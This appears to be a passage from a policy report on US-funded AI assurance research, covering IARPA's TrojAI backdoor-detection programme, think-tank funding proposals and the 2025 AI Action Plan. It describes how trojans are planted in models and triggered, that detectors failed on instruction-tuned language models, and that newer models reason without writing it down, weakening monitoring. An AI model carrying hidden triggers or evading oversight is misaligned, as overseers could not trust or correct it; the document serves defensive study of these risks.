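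AI systems have also changed since GARD was designed. Its research teams worked mainly on images, sound and video, and text was optional. An AI agent in 2026 may read thousands of web pages and emails, any of which an attacker could have written, and then act on what it has read. AI Forge's robustness challenges revisit the problem of resisting attacks with such agents in mind. GARD's scoring calculation still works for agents if evaluators count completed tasks instead of correct labels, but the score means little unless the attackers have had a chance to study the defence.

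## IARPA's TrojAI programme: one agency pays, another measures

An organisation that buys or downloads an AI model rarely knows everything that went into its training. Someone may have planted a backdoor, also called a trojan, that makes the model misbehave whenever a trigger appears in its input. The programme's web page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. It classifies everyone else correctly, so ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the problem.

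Developers could in principle prevent trojans by securing every dataset and supplier, but few can manage that. "The AI supply chain will probably always have holes," said Kiran Karra, a research engineer at Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that worked on the programme. IARPA therefore asked TrojAI researchers for software that could inspect a finished model and estimate how likely it was to contain a trojan.

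IARPA published its call in May 2019, and work began in 2020. In 2022 the agency extended the programme to more kinds of model and to repairing compromised ones. The fullest record is the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026). Kristopher Reese was IARPA's programme manager, and his co-authors include the researchers the agency paid and the people who tested their work.

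### How IARPA and the test teams divided the work

IARPA set the goals and paid four lead performers: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the government contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Most of them worked with university teams. NIST ran the tests with Johns Hopkins APL, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. TrojAI's testers built their own compromised models and kept many of them hidden, whereas GARD's had relied on published attacks.

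Over the whole programme they built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged in size from simple networks for jobs such as spotting malware to language models with nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

A fair test was difficult to build because a badly trained model can repeat the same mistake without any tampering, and a detector may flag this as a trojan. The test teams tried to prevent this by making every model accurate and hard to fool in other ways. Detectors still raised many false alarms, partly because clean models develop "natural trojans". A model that has mostly seen cows in fields, for example, may come to rely on the grass to recognise them. An attacker could exploit that shortcut like a planted one, so TrojAI's "clean" label meant only that the testers had not added a trojan.

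### One round, from training models to final score

In the June 2020 round, NIST published 1,000 image classifiers, some of them compromised, for teams to study. It withheld another 100 as a test set and 100 more as a holdout set for a final check. Any registered team could enter, including teams that IARPA wasn't paying.

Each team wrote a detector, packed it into a single file with all the software it needed, and sent the file to NIST. According to NIST's *Submission*, NIST's server then ran the detector on one hidden model at a time, inside a virtual machine with no network connection. The detector received the model and a few example images, and had to return the probability that the model was compromised. If it crashed or ran out of time, NIST entered 0.5. The server then posted the team's average score on a public leaderboard, and the team could try again about 12 hours later.

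IARPA wanted software that worked without researchers' help. If NIST had sent the hidden models to the teams and asked for answers, researchers might have examined the difficult ones by hand.

The score was the cross-entropy, an average penalty that grows steeply when a detector is confident and wrong. If a model is compromised and the detector gives probability *p*, the penalty is −ln(*p*). If the model is clean, it is −ln(1 − *p*). Suppose a detector examines four models:

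| Model | Truth | Detector's probability of a trojan | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Compromised | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| B | Clean | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| C | Compromised | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| D | Clean | 0.6 | 0.92 |

The average is 0.37. A detector that always output 0.5 would score 0.69, and teams had to get below half of that, 0.3465. This imaginary detector narrowly fails, even though it rates both compromised models as more suspicious than either clean one. If its developers changed the output for model D from 0.6 to 0.5, the average would fall to 0.31 and the detector would pass, though it would be no better at telling the models apart.

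Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers. The programme eventually changed its main measure to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen compromised model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The imaginary detector scores 1 with either answer for model D, so adjusting the probabilities doesn't help.

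NIST closed the June 2020 round in early August and ran the successful detectors on the holdout models. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists five submissions from four teams. The best had a cross-entropy of 0.22, but two missed the target this time, with 0.40 and 0.41. With only 100 models, the margin of error was about ±0.12, so chance could explain both misses. NIST concluded that the teams as a whole had not merely fitted their detectors to the test set.

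### Results from images to language models

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds between June 2020 and December 2024, not counting a round zero. The funded teams settled on two main approaches. *Trigger inversion* searches for a small change to the input that reliably makes the model give the same wrong answer. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. Weight analysis is fast, but it became much less effective on large models, where a trojan barely affects the overall statistics. Trigger inversion remained more effective as models grew, but it requires a lot of computing.

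The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion in selected rounds. The last row covers all submitted detectors.

| Round | Task of the models | Models in test set | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 504 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions about text | 360 | 0.92 |
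| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 |
| November 2023 | Spotting malicious Android apps | 120 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |
| October 2024 | Large language models trained to follow instructions | 136 | Below 0.6 |

The trigger-inversion figures somewhat overstate how well the method worked, because Reese and colleagues list only the rounds where it performed acceptably, a little over half. Even so, detection still worked very well when the programme moved from images to the smaller language models of 2021. Performers had to do a lot of new work for each kind of model, but they kept scoring above 0.9.

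The perfect score on large language models in April 2024 rests on only 12 test models, and NIST had admitted a compromised model to that round only if its trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers later tried the four detectors with perfect scores on models whose triggers were less reliable, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. An unreliable trigger may still suit an attacker who has many chances to use it. Results were much better in the same experiment on the question-answering models of 2023, where ROC-AUC typically fell by less than 0.05.

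In October 2024, the detectors did little better than chance at ranking 136 test models. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge and say traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. TrojAI's language models were also small by the standards of frontier AI companies, and the programme did not cover advanced reasoning models or AI agents. Its earlier scores are therefore not evidence that a frontier model can be scanned for trojans.

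The test teams had some success with linear probes, a simple interpretability method, on the April 2024 models. They trained these classifiers to recognise from a model's internal activity when a trojan was active. The probes averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 for one group of trojans and 0.865 for another. However, the researchers had planted the triggers themselves and could use them to train the probes, whereas a buyer would first have to find the trigger.

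The buyer also can't learn what a trojan does from a detector's single number. For a separate competition in 2024, members of the test teams built a tool to turn recovered triggers into recognisable pictures, and 100 people tried to identify the results from a list of eight options. Of these, 92% chose correctly for a clownfish but only 3% for an apple, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

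### Repairing a compromised model

Throwing away a compromised model can be expensive, so the later rounds also tested ways of removing trojans. NIST scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack it removed by the share of normal accuracy it kept. If an attack worked every time before the repair and 20% of the time afterwards, and accuracy fell from 90% to 81%, the score would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

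In the image round of June 2024, pruning parts of the network scored 0.52. SRI's method of rejecting suspicious inputs scored 0.79, and its method of correcting the model's internal activity scored above 0.9. Reese told AFCEA, an association for defence communications, that training a smaller model to imitate the original was also a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. He hoped the programme would lead to a commercial antivirus system for AI models. But no current method can guarantee that a trojan has been removed, and repairing a model that never had one usually reduces its accuracy somewhat.

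### What separate measurement gained

Testing on hidden models made it much harder for teams to overestimate their detectors. In the February 2021 round, a team led by Perspecta submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. If the team had graded its own work on the published models, it could have reported three successes. Its next detector did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round.

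The test teams also checked whether performers had gradually learned the test set through repeated submissions. If they had, their detectors would have done much better on the test set than on the holdout set, which performers could not try repeatedly. The researchers found no significant gap in the examples they studied from that round. This is good evidence that repeated submissions had not inflated the scores, at least for models of the same kind as the published ones.

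A common test also made results comparable, which results from separate papers rarely are. When Kulp-McDowall announced the third round, NIST had already run every detector still on file against the new test set, so nobody could leave out a bad result. Researchers could also combine detectors from rival teams. In 10 of the first 11 rounds, counting round zero, a combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single entry. In February 2021, combining detectors reduced cross-entropy from 0.32 to 0.23, although combinations were less consistent on holdout models.

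The experiment on unreliable triggers was possible because NIST had kept models that failed to qualify for the official rounds. A performer would have had little reason to collect models that made its own detector look worse.

### What it cost

NIST built the models for each round together and then divided them into published and hidden sets, so a detector could do well by learning features peculiar to that round's models. The test teams tried image detectors on neighbouring rounds, and many that had done well on their own round did poorly. One group's detectors became more general from round to round. From the ninth round, NIST required every detector to be able to retrain itself on new models, which made specialisation easier to correct but did not prevent it. Holding back whole types of trojan, as well as individual models, would have been a tougher test.

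The share of compromised models was artificial as well. In a test set of 100 models, half of them compromised, a detector that catches 90% of compromised models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would raise 45 correct alarms and five false ones. If a company used it to scan 1,000 downloaded models, only one of them compromised, it would raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one. ROC-AUC is the same in both cases, so a detector with an excellent leaderboard score could still raise so many false alarms that its users would soon switch it off.

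Test models also took a long time to make. Even a simple image classifier needed five to ten hours on a powerful AI chip, and the programme needed hundreds of models for a round. The language-model rounds became possible when Meta released the first of its LLaMA models in February 2023. The first of those rounds came 14 months later, with 24 models in all. The programme was nearly over by the time the results for instruction-following models showed how badly detection was failing.

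Performers had to turn research code into software that could run without supervision on somebody else's machine. This was a reasonable demand, since a buyer would want the same, but it took time away from research and did not keep the detectors usable for long. When the test teams tried some older image detectors on the models of September 2022, the detectors could not load the files because of an upgrade to a standard software library. Outside researchers used the published models, but fewer took part than IARPA had hoped.

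TrojAI separated performers from testers when evaluating individual detectors, but not when evaluating the programme as a whole. Reese and colleagues, who had run, worked on and tested the programme, conclude that it achieved its core objectives. Their frankness about language models makes this conclusion more credible. But IARPA originally wanted software that could find trojans before a system went into use, and the programme did not deliver that for the models most organisations now want to use.

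## The think-tank memos of 2025: funding assurance research through existing agencies

In February 2025, the White House asked the public for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. On 29 April it asked which AI research the government should support over the next three to five years. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, those later answers would help officials rewrite the previous administration's National AI R&D Strategic Plan.

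Several think tanks proposed more research on making AI reliable and secure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which works on innovation policy, answered the first request. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) answered both. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published two memos, Kraprayoon's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (2025) and *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. The think tanks mostly wanted DARPA, NSF and other existing agencies to fund the work.

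The people behind these proposals were closely connected. Jam Kraprayoon was a researcher at IAPS, and both FAS memos came out of a six-month fellowship in AI safety policy. The acknowledgements in the interpretability memo list four people, including Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, who also worked on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). The agreement among the memos is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, and some of the advisers work in the field that would receive the money.

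### What the money was for

IFP wanted "moonshots", large projects with an ambitious technical goal. One would map how today's AI models process information, which IFP compared in ambition to the Human Genome Project. Another would use AI to help prove mathematically that software is free of bugs. DARPA's HACMS programme had already used such proofs to protect a helicopter, but they take a lot of human effort. IFP's example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which took five years to verify. IFP also proposed research on tamper-resistant hardware, and a military data centre that could withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers.

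IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) put more weight on security and testing. It listed five priorities:

- security of the hardware and infrastructure that AI runs on
- protection of the models themselves against theft and misuse
- the safety of AI agents, including groups of agents that interact
- better evaluations
- how language models learn and reason, and how their abilities change as they grow.

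Interpretability had no entry of its own in the IAPS list, although the last priority overlaps with it. IAPS also suggested research centres at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which would study explainability among other subjects, and a broader version of TrojAI that would develop a full range of defences against tampering. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI* on the strategic plan later added methods for monitoring adversaries' AI. Kraprayoon's memo had nearly the same priorities as the IAPS list, grouped under emergent capabilities, hardware security and a world with many agents.

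The FAS interpretability memo focused on what operators could do if they understood a model better. Developers can already edit a fact inside a model or make it forget dangerous material, but both tend to damage its performance elsewhere. Knowing how the model stores knowledge might let developers make these changes with less damage. It might also help them block jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, which they can currently find only by trial and error.

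### A consortium, fast grants and temporary managers

Kraprayoon's main proposal was a research consortium led by DARPA and NSF, with AI companies and universities as members. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get early access to the results, shared intellectual property, and government-funded researchers working on problems they had met in deploying their products. They would keep full commercial rights, while the government could use the results for its own purposes. The consortium would use other transaction agreements.

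For smaller projects, Kraprayoon wanted NSF to make more use of EAGER and RAPID, its existing schemes for quick grants. The memo cites an earlier NSF quick-grant scheme that produced "transformative" results in more than 10% of projects. Without the figure for ordinary grants, it is hard to tell whether speed contributed to those results.

A new fellowship would supply researchers and grant managers through two tracks. One would give doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers money, computing and time in government laboratories. The other would hire researchers for fixed terms as "rapid grant program managers" to run the quick grants. The best could go on to manage larger programmes at NSF or DARPA.

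Like DARPA's managers, these managers would have fixed terms and some freedom to back risky ideas. But because they would award small, separate grants, they would have much less influence over whether the results fit together. The proposal is closer to a faster NSF than to a small DARPA, which may suit early work on questions nobody yet knows how to turn into a programme.

Kraprayoon estimated that the fellowship, including its grants, would cost about $40 million a year, but gave no estimate for the consortium. He also suggested a cheaper start, in which agencies could redirect 5 to 10% of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance, and NSF could pilot the fellowship for $5 million to $10 million. An agency that spends $200 million on AI research would have to redirect $10 million to $20 million of it, taking that money from other AI researchers. The redirection needs no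 new law, but Kraprayoon acknowledged that the full aim would need dedicated funding from Congress.

### Prizes, agreements and purchasing

IFP preferred that the government pay for results. Its interpretability project would run through defence agencies, and military and intelligence users would describe the kind of understanding they needed. The government could then offer prizes for new techniques or make advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that meets set criteria. The government would not have to pay for failed work, but this approach requires criteria that judges can apply to the results.

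Some of IFP's prize ideas would have been easier to judge than others. A judge can test whether a chip enclosure resists tampering, at least against known methods. But IFP also suggested a prize for openly released models with "positive proof that they have no back doors". Nobody could have judged the entries with confidence because, as IFP acknowledged, there was no reliable way to detect backdoors. TrojAI's final report reached a similar conclusion about large language models a year later.

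The FAS interpretability memo proposed several ways to fund the research. Under the most conventional one, the White House would name interpretability as a strategic priority, the budget office would tell agencies to plan for it, DARPA and NSF would request the money, and Congress would decide whether to grant it. The memo also proposed research agreements between agencies, AI companies and interpretability organisations. Red teams would look for weaknesses that matter to national security, much as SABER does for military vehicles, and interpretability researchers would then try to fix them.

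The memo's most unusual proposal was for federal agencies to favour interpretable systems when they buy AI, by treating a lack of understanding as a cost. Suppose an agency has a bid of $10 million for a system it can inspect and another of $9.5 million for one it can't. If it values the risk of the second system at $1 million, that system's effective price rises to $10.5 million, and the agency would choose the first. This could influence companies without needing a research budget, but somebody has to justify the $1 million. The memo acknowledges that nobody can yet rank systems by how interpretable they are. Until they can, a buyer may reward whichever product gives the most fluent explanations, whether or not they are true.

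| Proposal | Main mechanisms | Agencies named | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraprayoon | Consortium, fast grants, prizes, fellowship | DARPA, NSF, IARPA, White House science office | About $40 million a year for the fellowship and its grants; none given for the consortium |
| Federation of American Scientists, interpretability memo | Research funding, tax credits, agreements with companies, preference in purchasing | DARPA, NSF, CAISI, NIST | No total |
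| IFP | Moonshots, prizes, advance market commitments | DARPA, NSF, Department of Defense, NIST | None given for the moonshots |
| IAPS | Shared priorities and roadmaps, research centres, broader TrojAI | White House science office, Department of Energy, IARPA, NIST | None given for the research |

### Whether companies would pay for the research anyway

All of these proposals depend on the claim that markets underfund the research. The government made a similar claim in its April request (Federal Register, 2025), promising particular attention to areas that industry was unlikely to address because they might bring no immediate commercial return. This gave respondents a reason to identify such areas, though IFP had already made the underfunding argument in its earlier response.

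In the memo, Kraprayoon accepted that companies will fix failures their customers notice, such as bad service from a chatbot, but expected them to neglect three other areas. Basic research on how new abilities emerge is expensive and may not lead to a product. Defending AI infrastructure against a hostile state takes years, and companies may not coordinate without a clear sign that somebody will buy the result. When agents from many companies interact and cause harm, it may be unclear who is liable, so no single company has a strong reason to prevent it. IFP added that an AI company that spends heavily on security may fall behind in the race with its competitors.

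An AI company could easily match Kraprayoon's $40 million fellowship if it wanted to. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) put private AI investment by US firms at $109.1 billion in 2024. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. The fellowship's $40 million is about 0.03% of that balance. These totals don't measure how much companies spend on safety research.

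Some companies also do and publish a good deal of this research. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 35 posts from its interpretability team and 50 from its alignment team. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) described an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, and released the code publicly. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

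AI companies have commercial reasons for this interest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that opaque models are hard to use for decisions that the law requires to be explainable. Companies also need to find out why their own models misbehave. The claim that industry ignores interpretability was therefore doubtful in 2025 and is wrong now.

Two of the world's best-resourced interpretability teams now do less of the slow, basic research that governments usually fund. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. It now gives more attention to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) described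 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

This could be a market failure or sound judgement about research that wasn't working, and the two explanations have opposite implications for a public funder. Lindsey's reasons include urgent demand for help with current models, which supports the first explanation. But the website AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that DeepMind's leading technique had produced disappointing results, which supports the second. A funder could learn more from several modest projects with demanding tests than from committing at the start to something on the scale of the genome project.

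### Whether public money would add research or replace it

Neither FAS memo estimates how much of the proposed research would happen without government support. That probably depends more on who gets the money and what they do with it than on total funding.

Tax credits for companies that do interpretability research would be the most wasteful option, because they would also reward companies for work they were going to do anyway. Kraprayoon's consortium has a milder form of the same problem. Companies would find it attractive to join because public researchers would work on their deployment problems, but those are the problems companies have most reason to solve at their own expense. The government would need to reserve some of the researchers' time for questions that no member would pay to answer.

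If the supply of experts is fixed, a large public programme will hire some of its staff away from other safety work. Training new researchers is more likely to increase the total amount of safety research. Fellowships for doctoral students increase the supply of experts, but only after some years, and companies may then hire the graduates.

Access to models is also scarce. In 2026 Goodfire reported that neurons, the small units inside a model, are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. But testingthewaters (2026) observed in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models whose designs are secret. A university team with a large grant but no access would face the same obstacle. Kraprayoon's requirement that companies contribute their models may therefore matter more than the funding.

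The case for public funding is stronger for shared tests and for security against hostile states. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* found that the most cost-effective priorities were common resources, assessment methods and incident response plans, while the most important priorities tended to need action by governments or large institutions. Irregular is a security company with a stake in the subject, but its conclusion about common resources fits DARPA's experience with GARD, whose testing tools outlasted its defences.

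### What $10 million can buy

IAPS also supported a survey that tried to establish which research should be funded first. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, including Kraprayoon, invited 515 researchers to respond for *Expert Survey* (2025), and 53 did. Respondents rated the areas they knew, from a list of 105, for importance and tractability on a scale from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in economic damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

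| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Security of interacting agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
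| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The market argument is strongest for the security work at the bottom of this selection, but respondents thought $10 million would achieve least there. O'Brien and colleagues recommended larger programmes lasting two to five years for such problems, and smaller sums for independent evaluations, oversight tools and testbeds for groups of agents. On this evidence, Kraprayoon's fast grants suit the evaluations, tools and testbeds much better than the security problems, which need something closer to a full DARPA programme.

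The ranking is fragile because only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it 4 instead of 5, its score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.83, putting it third. The researchers had also invited many people for having written leading papers in the listed areas, and could not check whether respondents favoured their own subjects. They asked readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many. Kraprayoon is bolder in the memo, writing of "substantial expert consensus" on priorities.

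### The dispute over interpretability

In the survey, interpretability ranked among the more promising areas but well below evaluations. However, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* for scaling down research that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its individual neurons and the circuits they form.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's theoretical argument is that an AI model is too complex to explain from its smallest parts, just as the weather is too complex to forecast by following every molecule. The numbers that define an advanced model fill terabytes. If a paragraph could explain all of its behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far simpler model. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

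Interpretability methods had also produced disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a model, hardly changed in one test when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A months-long study of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model found neurons that seemed responsible for one task, but those neurons accounted for less of the model's behaviour when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, DeepMind's leading technique, are meant to separate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, but they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

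This is good evidence against the more ambitious promises, but it covers less than the essay's title suggests. According to the newsletter version, Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The version on the AI Frontiers website says this only of its researchers' work on sparse autoencoders, which are one technique. Hendrycks and Hiscott also favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach they call "top-down" and one Hendrycks has worked on himself. Most government plans use "interpretability" broadly enough to include that approach, so the essay objects to only one way of doing interpretability research.

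Amodei, a supporter of interpretability research, argued in April 2025 that each advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. The FAS memo acknowledged the scepticism about interpretability and recommended evaluations and control measures alongside it.

The complexity argument is also weaker when the question is narrow. Researchers can learn whether a model recognises that it is being tested without explaining the whole model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about DeepMind's change of direction, Neel Nanda named Anthropic's research on this question in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a particular influence. TrojAI's linear probes also answered a narrow question, though only because the researchers already knew the triggers. The objection about unusual cases still applies to any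 claim that a model has no hidden faults.

Events since 2025 have supported both sides. The two companies' retreat from full explanations supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about the original goal. But Lindsey also reported that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching misbehaviour. That makes inspecting the model's internal activity more valuable.

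For a government, this favours the FAS memo's targeted agreements over IFP's proposed map of an AI model. The Human Genome Project had a clear end point, and the genome changed little while scientists sequenced it. Nobody has defined what a complete map of an AI model would contain, and companies would probably have replaced the model by the time researchers finished mapping it.

### What later appeared in policy

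The Action Plan of July 2025 included several of these ideas. It called for a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and for the new strategic plan to cover the same subjects. It also recommended high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, similar to the one IFP had proposed. AI Forge later brought DARPA and NSF together and used a consortium, as Kraprayoon had suggested. In April 2026, at NSF's request, the National Academies' meeting *Securing AI Systems* (2026) sought to identify research priorities for AI security, though Kraprayoon had wanted a yearly survey of progress.

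None of this shows that the memos caused the policies. The government's 2019 research plan and the National Security Commission on AI's 2021 report had already recommended more federal investment in interpretability, and DARPA had run programmes on explanation and robustness for years. Officials could have made the same proposals without reading the think tanks' work.

The plan also left out things the think tanks wanted. Joe O'Brien, the survey's lead author, welcomed the DARPA programme in IAPS's published reaction but hoped it would cover more subjects that industry was neglecting, such as interactions between AI agents.

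## The AI Action Plan of July 2025 and what followed

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its 103 recommendations cover subjects including electricity supply, chip exports and job training. Three concern interpretability, control and robustness, and one of these led to AI Forge.

### Why the White House wanted the research

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) argues in five sentences that breakthroughs in explaining and predicting the behaviour of AI systems would let the United States make fuller use of AI in national security. According to the plan, engineers know in general how large language models work, but often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. This can make it hard to predict what a system will do, and an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence or other settings where lives are at stake.

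The White House therefore wanted the research mainly so that the military and intelligence agencies could use more AI. Many safety researchers want it because a powerful system could do serious harm if nobody understands it. The two reasons justify much of the same work but imply different stopping points. An officer who uses a model to sort intelligence reports needs to know how often it makes mistakes and on what kind of report. Someone who suspects that a model would act against its operators needs to know what it would do in untested situations, and a good record on intelligence reports doesn't settle that.

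The argument also gives little support for its step from explaining a model to predicting it. Radiologists in the XAI programme learned to predict an algorithm's behaviour without an explanation of how it worked. Evaluations may sometimes make models predictable more cheaply than interpretability does. The plan covers evaluations in a separate section with its own recommendations.

### Three recommendations and what they left open

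The first recommendation was for DARPA, working with CAISI and NSF, to lead a "technology development program" on the three subjects. The second was to prioritise them in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which is meant to guide federal spending on AI research. The third was for several departments, NSF and academic partners to organise a hackathon where people from American universities would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

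Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* compared the hackathon to Hack the Pentagon, a competition that began in the last year of the Obama administration and invited outsiders to attack defence systems and report what they found. That format suits security vulnerabilities, because a successful attack shows that one exists. It is less clear how a visiting student would demonstrate that a system lacks transparency. The term "use control" is ambiguous, since it could mean controlling who uses a system or what the system does.

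The White House attached no budget, deadline or measure of success to any of the three recommendations. It was reasonable to leave the technical targets to DARPA, whose programme managers set such targets as part of their job. But a budget and a deadline would have been the most useful things for the White House to supply. The second recommendation also competes with another passage in the Action Plan, which says the same strategic plan should prioritise research that makes AI more capable. The White House did not say which should come first if there isn't enough money for both.

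The recommendations had no legal force either. Breaking Defense pointed out that the plan is not an executive order and does not direct anyone to act. President Trump signed three executive orders on the day of its release, but they dealt with political neutrality in the AI that agencies buy, exports of American AI, and permits for data centres. Jenny Marron of IAPS asked whether the security parts of the plan would get orders too. She thought that without them, agencies that had just lost money and staff would have to make trade-offs that could endanger the plan.

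### Reactions

Commentators disagreed about the passage's significance. Nonnecke, in *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, described a "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. AEI's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), published five days after the plan, listed interpretability among the high-stakes gaps that the plan overlooked. The White House clearly had not overlooked the subject, but Nonnecke's description is too generous for three unfunded recommendations out of 103.

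Defence specialists were mostly pleased. Breaking Defense counted about 19 recommendations that mention the Department of Defense and singled out the DARPA programme as particularly interesting. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), Caleb Withers welcomed the recognition that the national security agencies have a role in "sending a demand signal" for interpretable, controllable and robust systems. This is a good argument for involving DARPA, because a company is more likely to build a feature that a large customer has asked for. But such a signal works best when the customer also refuses to buy systems without the feature, and none of the three recommendations concerns purchasing.

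At IAPS, Bill Anderson-Samways wanted DARPA to go further and fund research on the security of AI hardware and its supply chain. Without it, he argued, the high-security data centres recommended elsewhere in the plan would not withstand attacks by the most capable states. His colleagues Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien objected to the plan's emphasis on a race with China. They thought it played down a danger both countries share, that AI systems could operate outside anyone's control. The plan does not mention this danger in its case for interpretability. Guest and O'Brien suggested that the two governments might agree to keep models reasoning in readable human language.

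### The House hearing of January 2026

On 14 January 2026 a subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing on the plan with Michael Kratsios. He directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had led the drafting of the plan and was overseeing its implementation. Members wanted to know which recommendations mattered most, what might delay them and how Congress could help.

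The House Science Committee's briefing paper for the hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), briefly defines terms that the plan leaves undefined. It defines AI control as ensuring that AI systems "remain in human control", which is close to what safety researchers worry about. It defines robustness as withstanding attacks "from adversaries such as China", a narrower aim than that of DARPA's GARD programme, which was also meant to protect civilian systems.

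Committee staff listed progress on other recommendations, but none on interpretability, control or robustness. NSF had already offered up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can operate remotely with AI, and had agreed to put $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chip company NVIDIA, into a set of fully open AI models for science. University researchers could still study those open models, though the frontier companies' own models may behave differently.

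According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), Kratsios told the subcommittee that the plan's three main priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Research on understanding AI systems could fit under innovation, but he evidently didn't emphasize it.

### What became of the recommendations

| Recommendation | Position in early December 2026 |
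|---|---|
| DARPA-led programme with CAISI and NSF | Done: DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026 |
| Priority in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan | Not done: the White House appears not to have published the new plan |
| Hackathon | No sign that it took place |

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, with CAISI as a close collaborator, just over ten months after the Action Plan was published. The plan recommended launching a programme, so the agencies have met the recommendation regardless of what the research achieves.

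The strategic plan has made much less visible progress. The April 2025 request for comments was still the latest step the committee's staff could cite nine months later. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress on computing research, came out in May 2026. It cites the Action Plan to justify the government's AI spending and mentions no new strategic plan.

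Other documents have partly filled the gap. In September 2025 Kratsios and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, sent agency heads a memo on research priorities. According to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025), the memo's key areas for AI included "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" as well as adversarial robustness. The council's report repeats the first three terms almost word for word.

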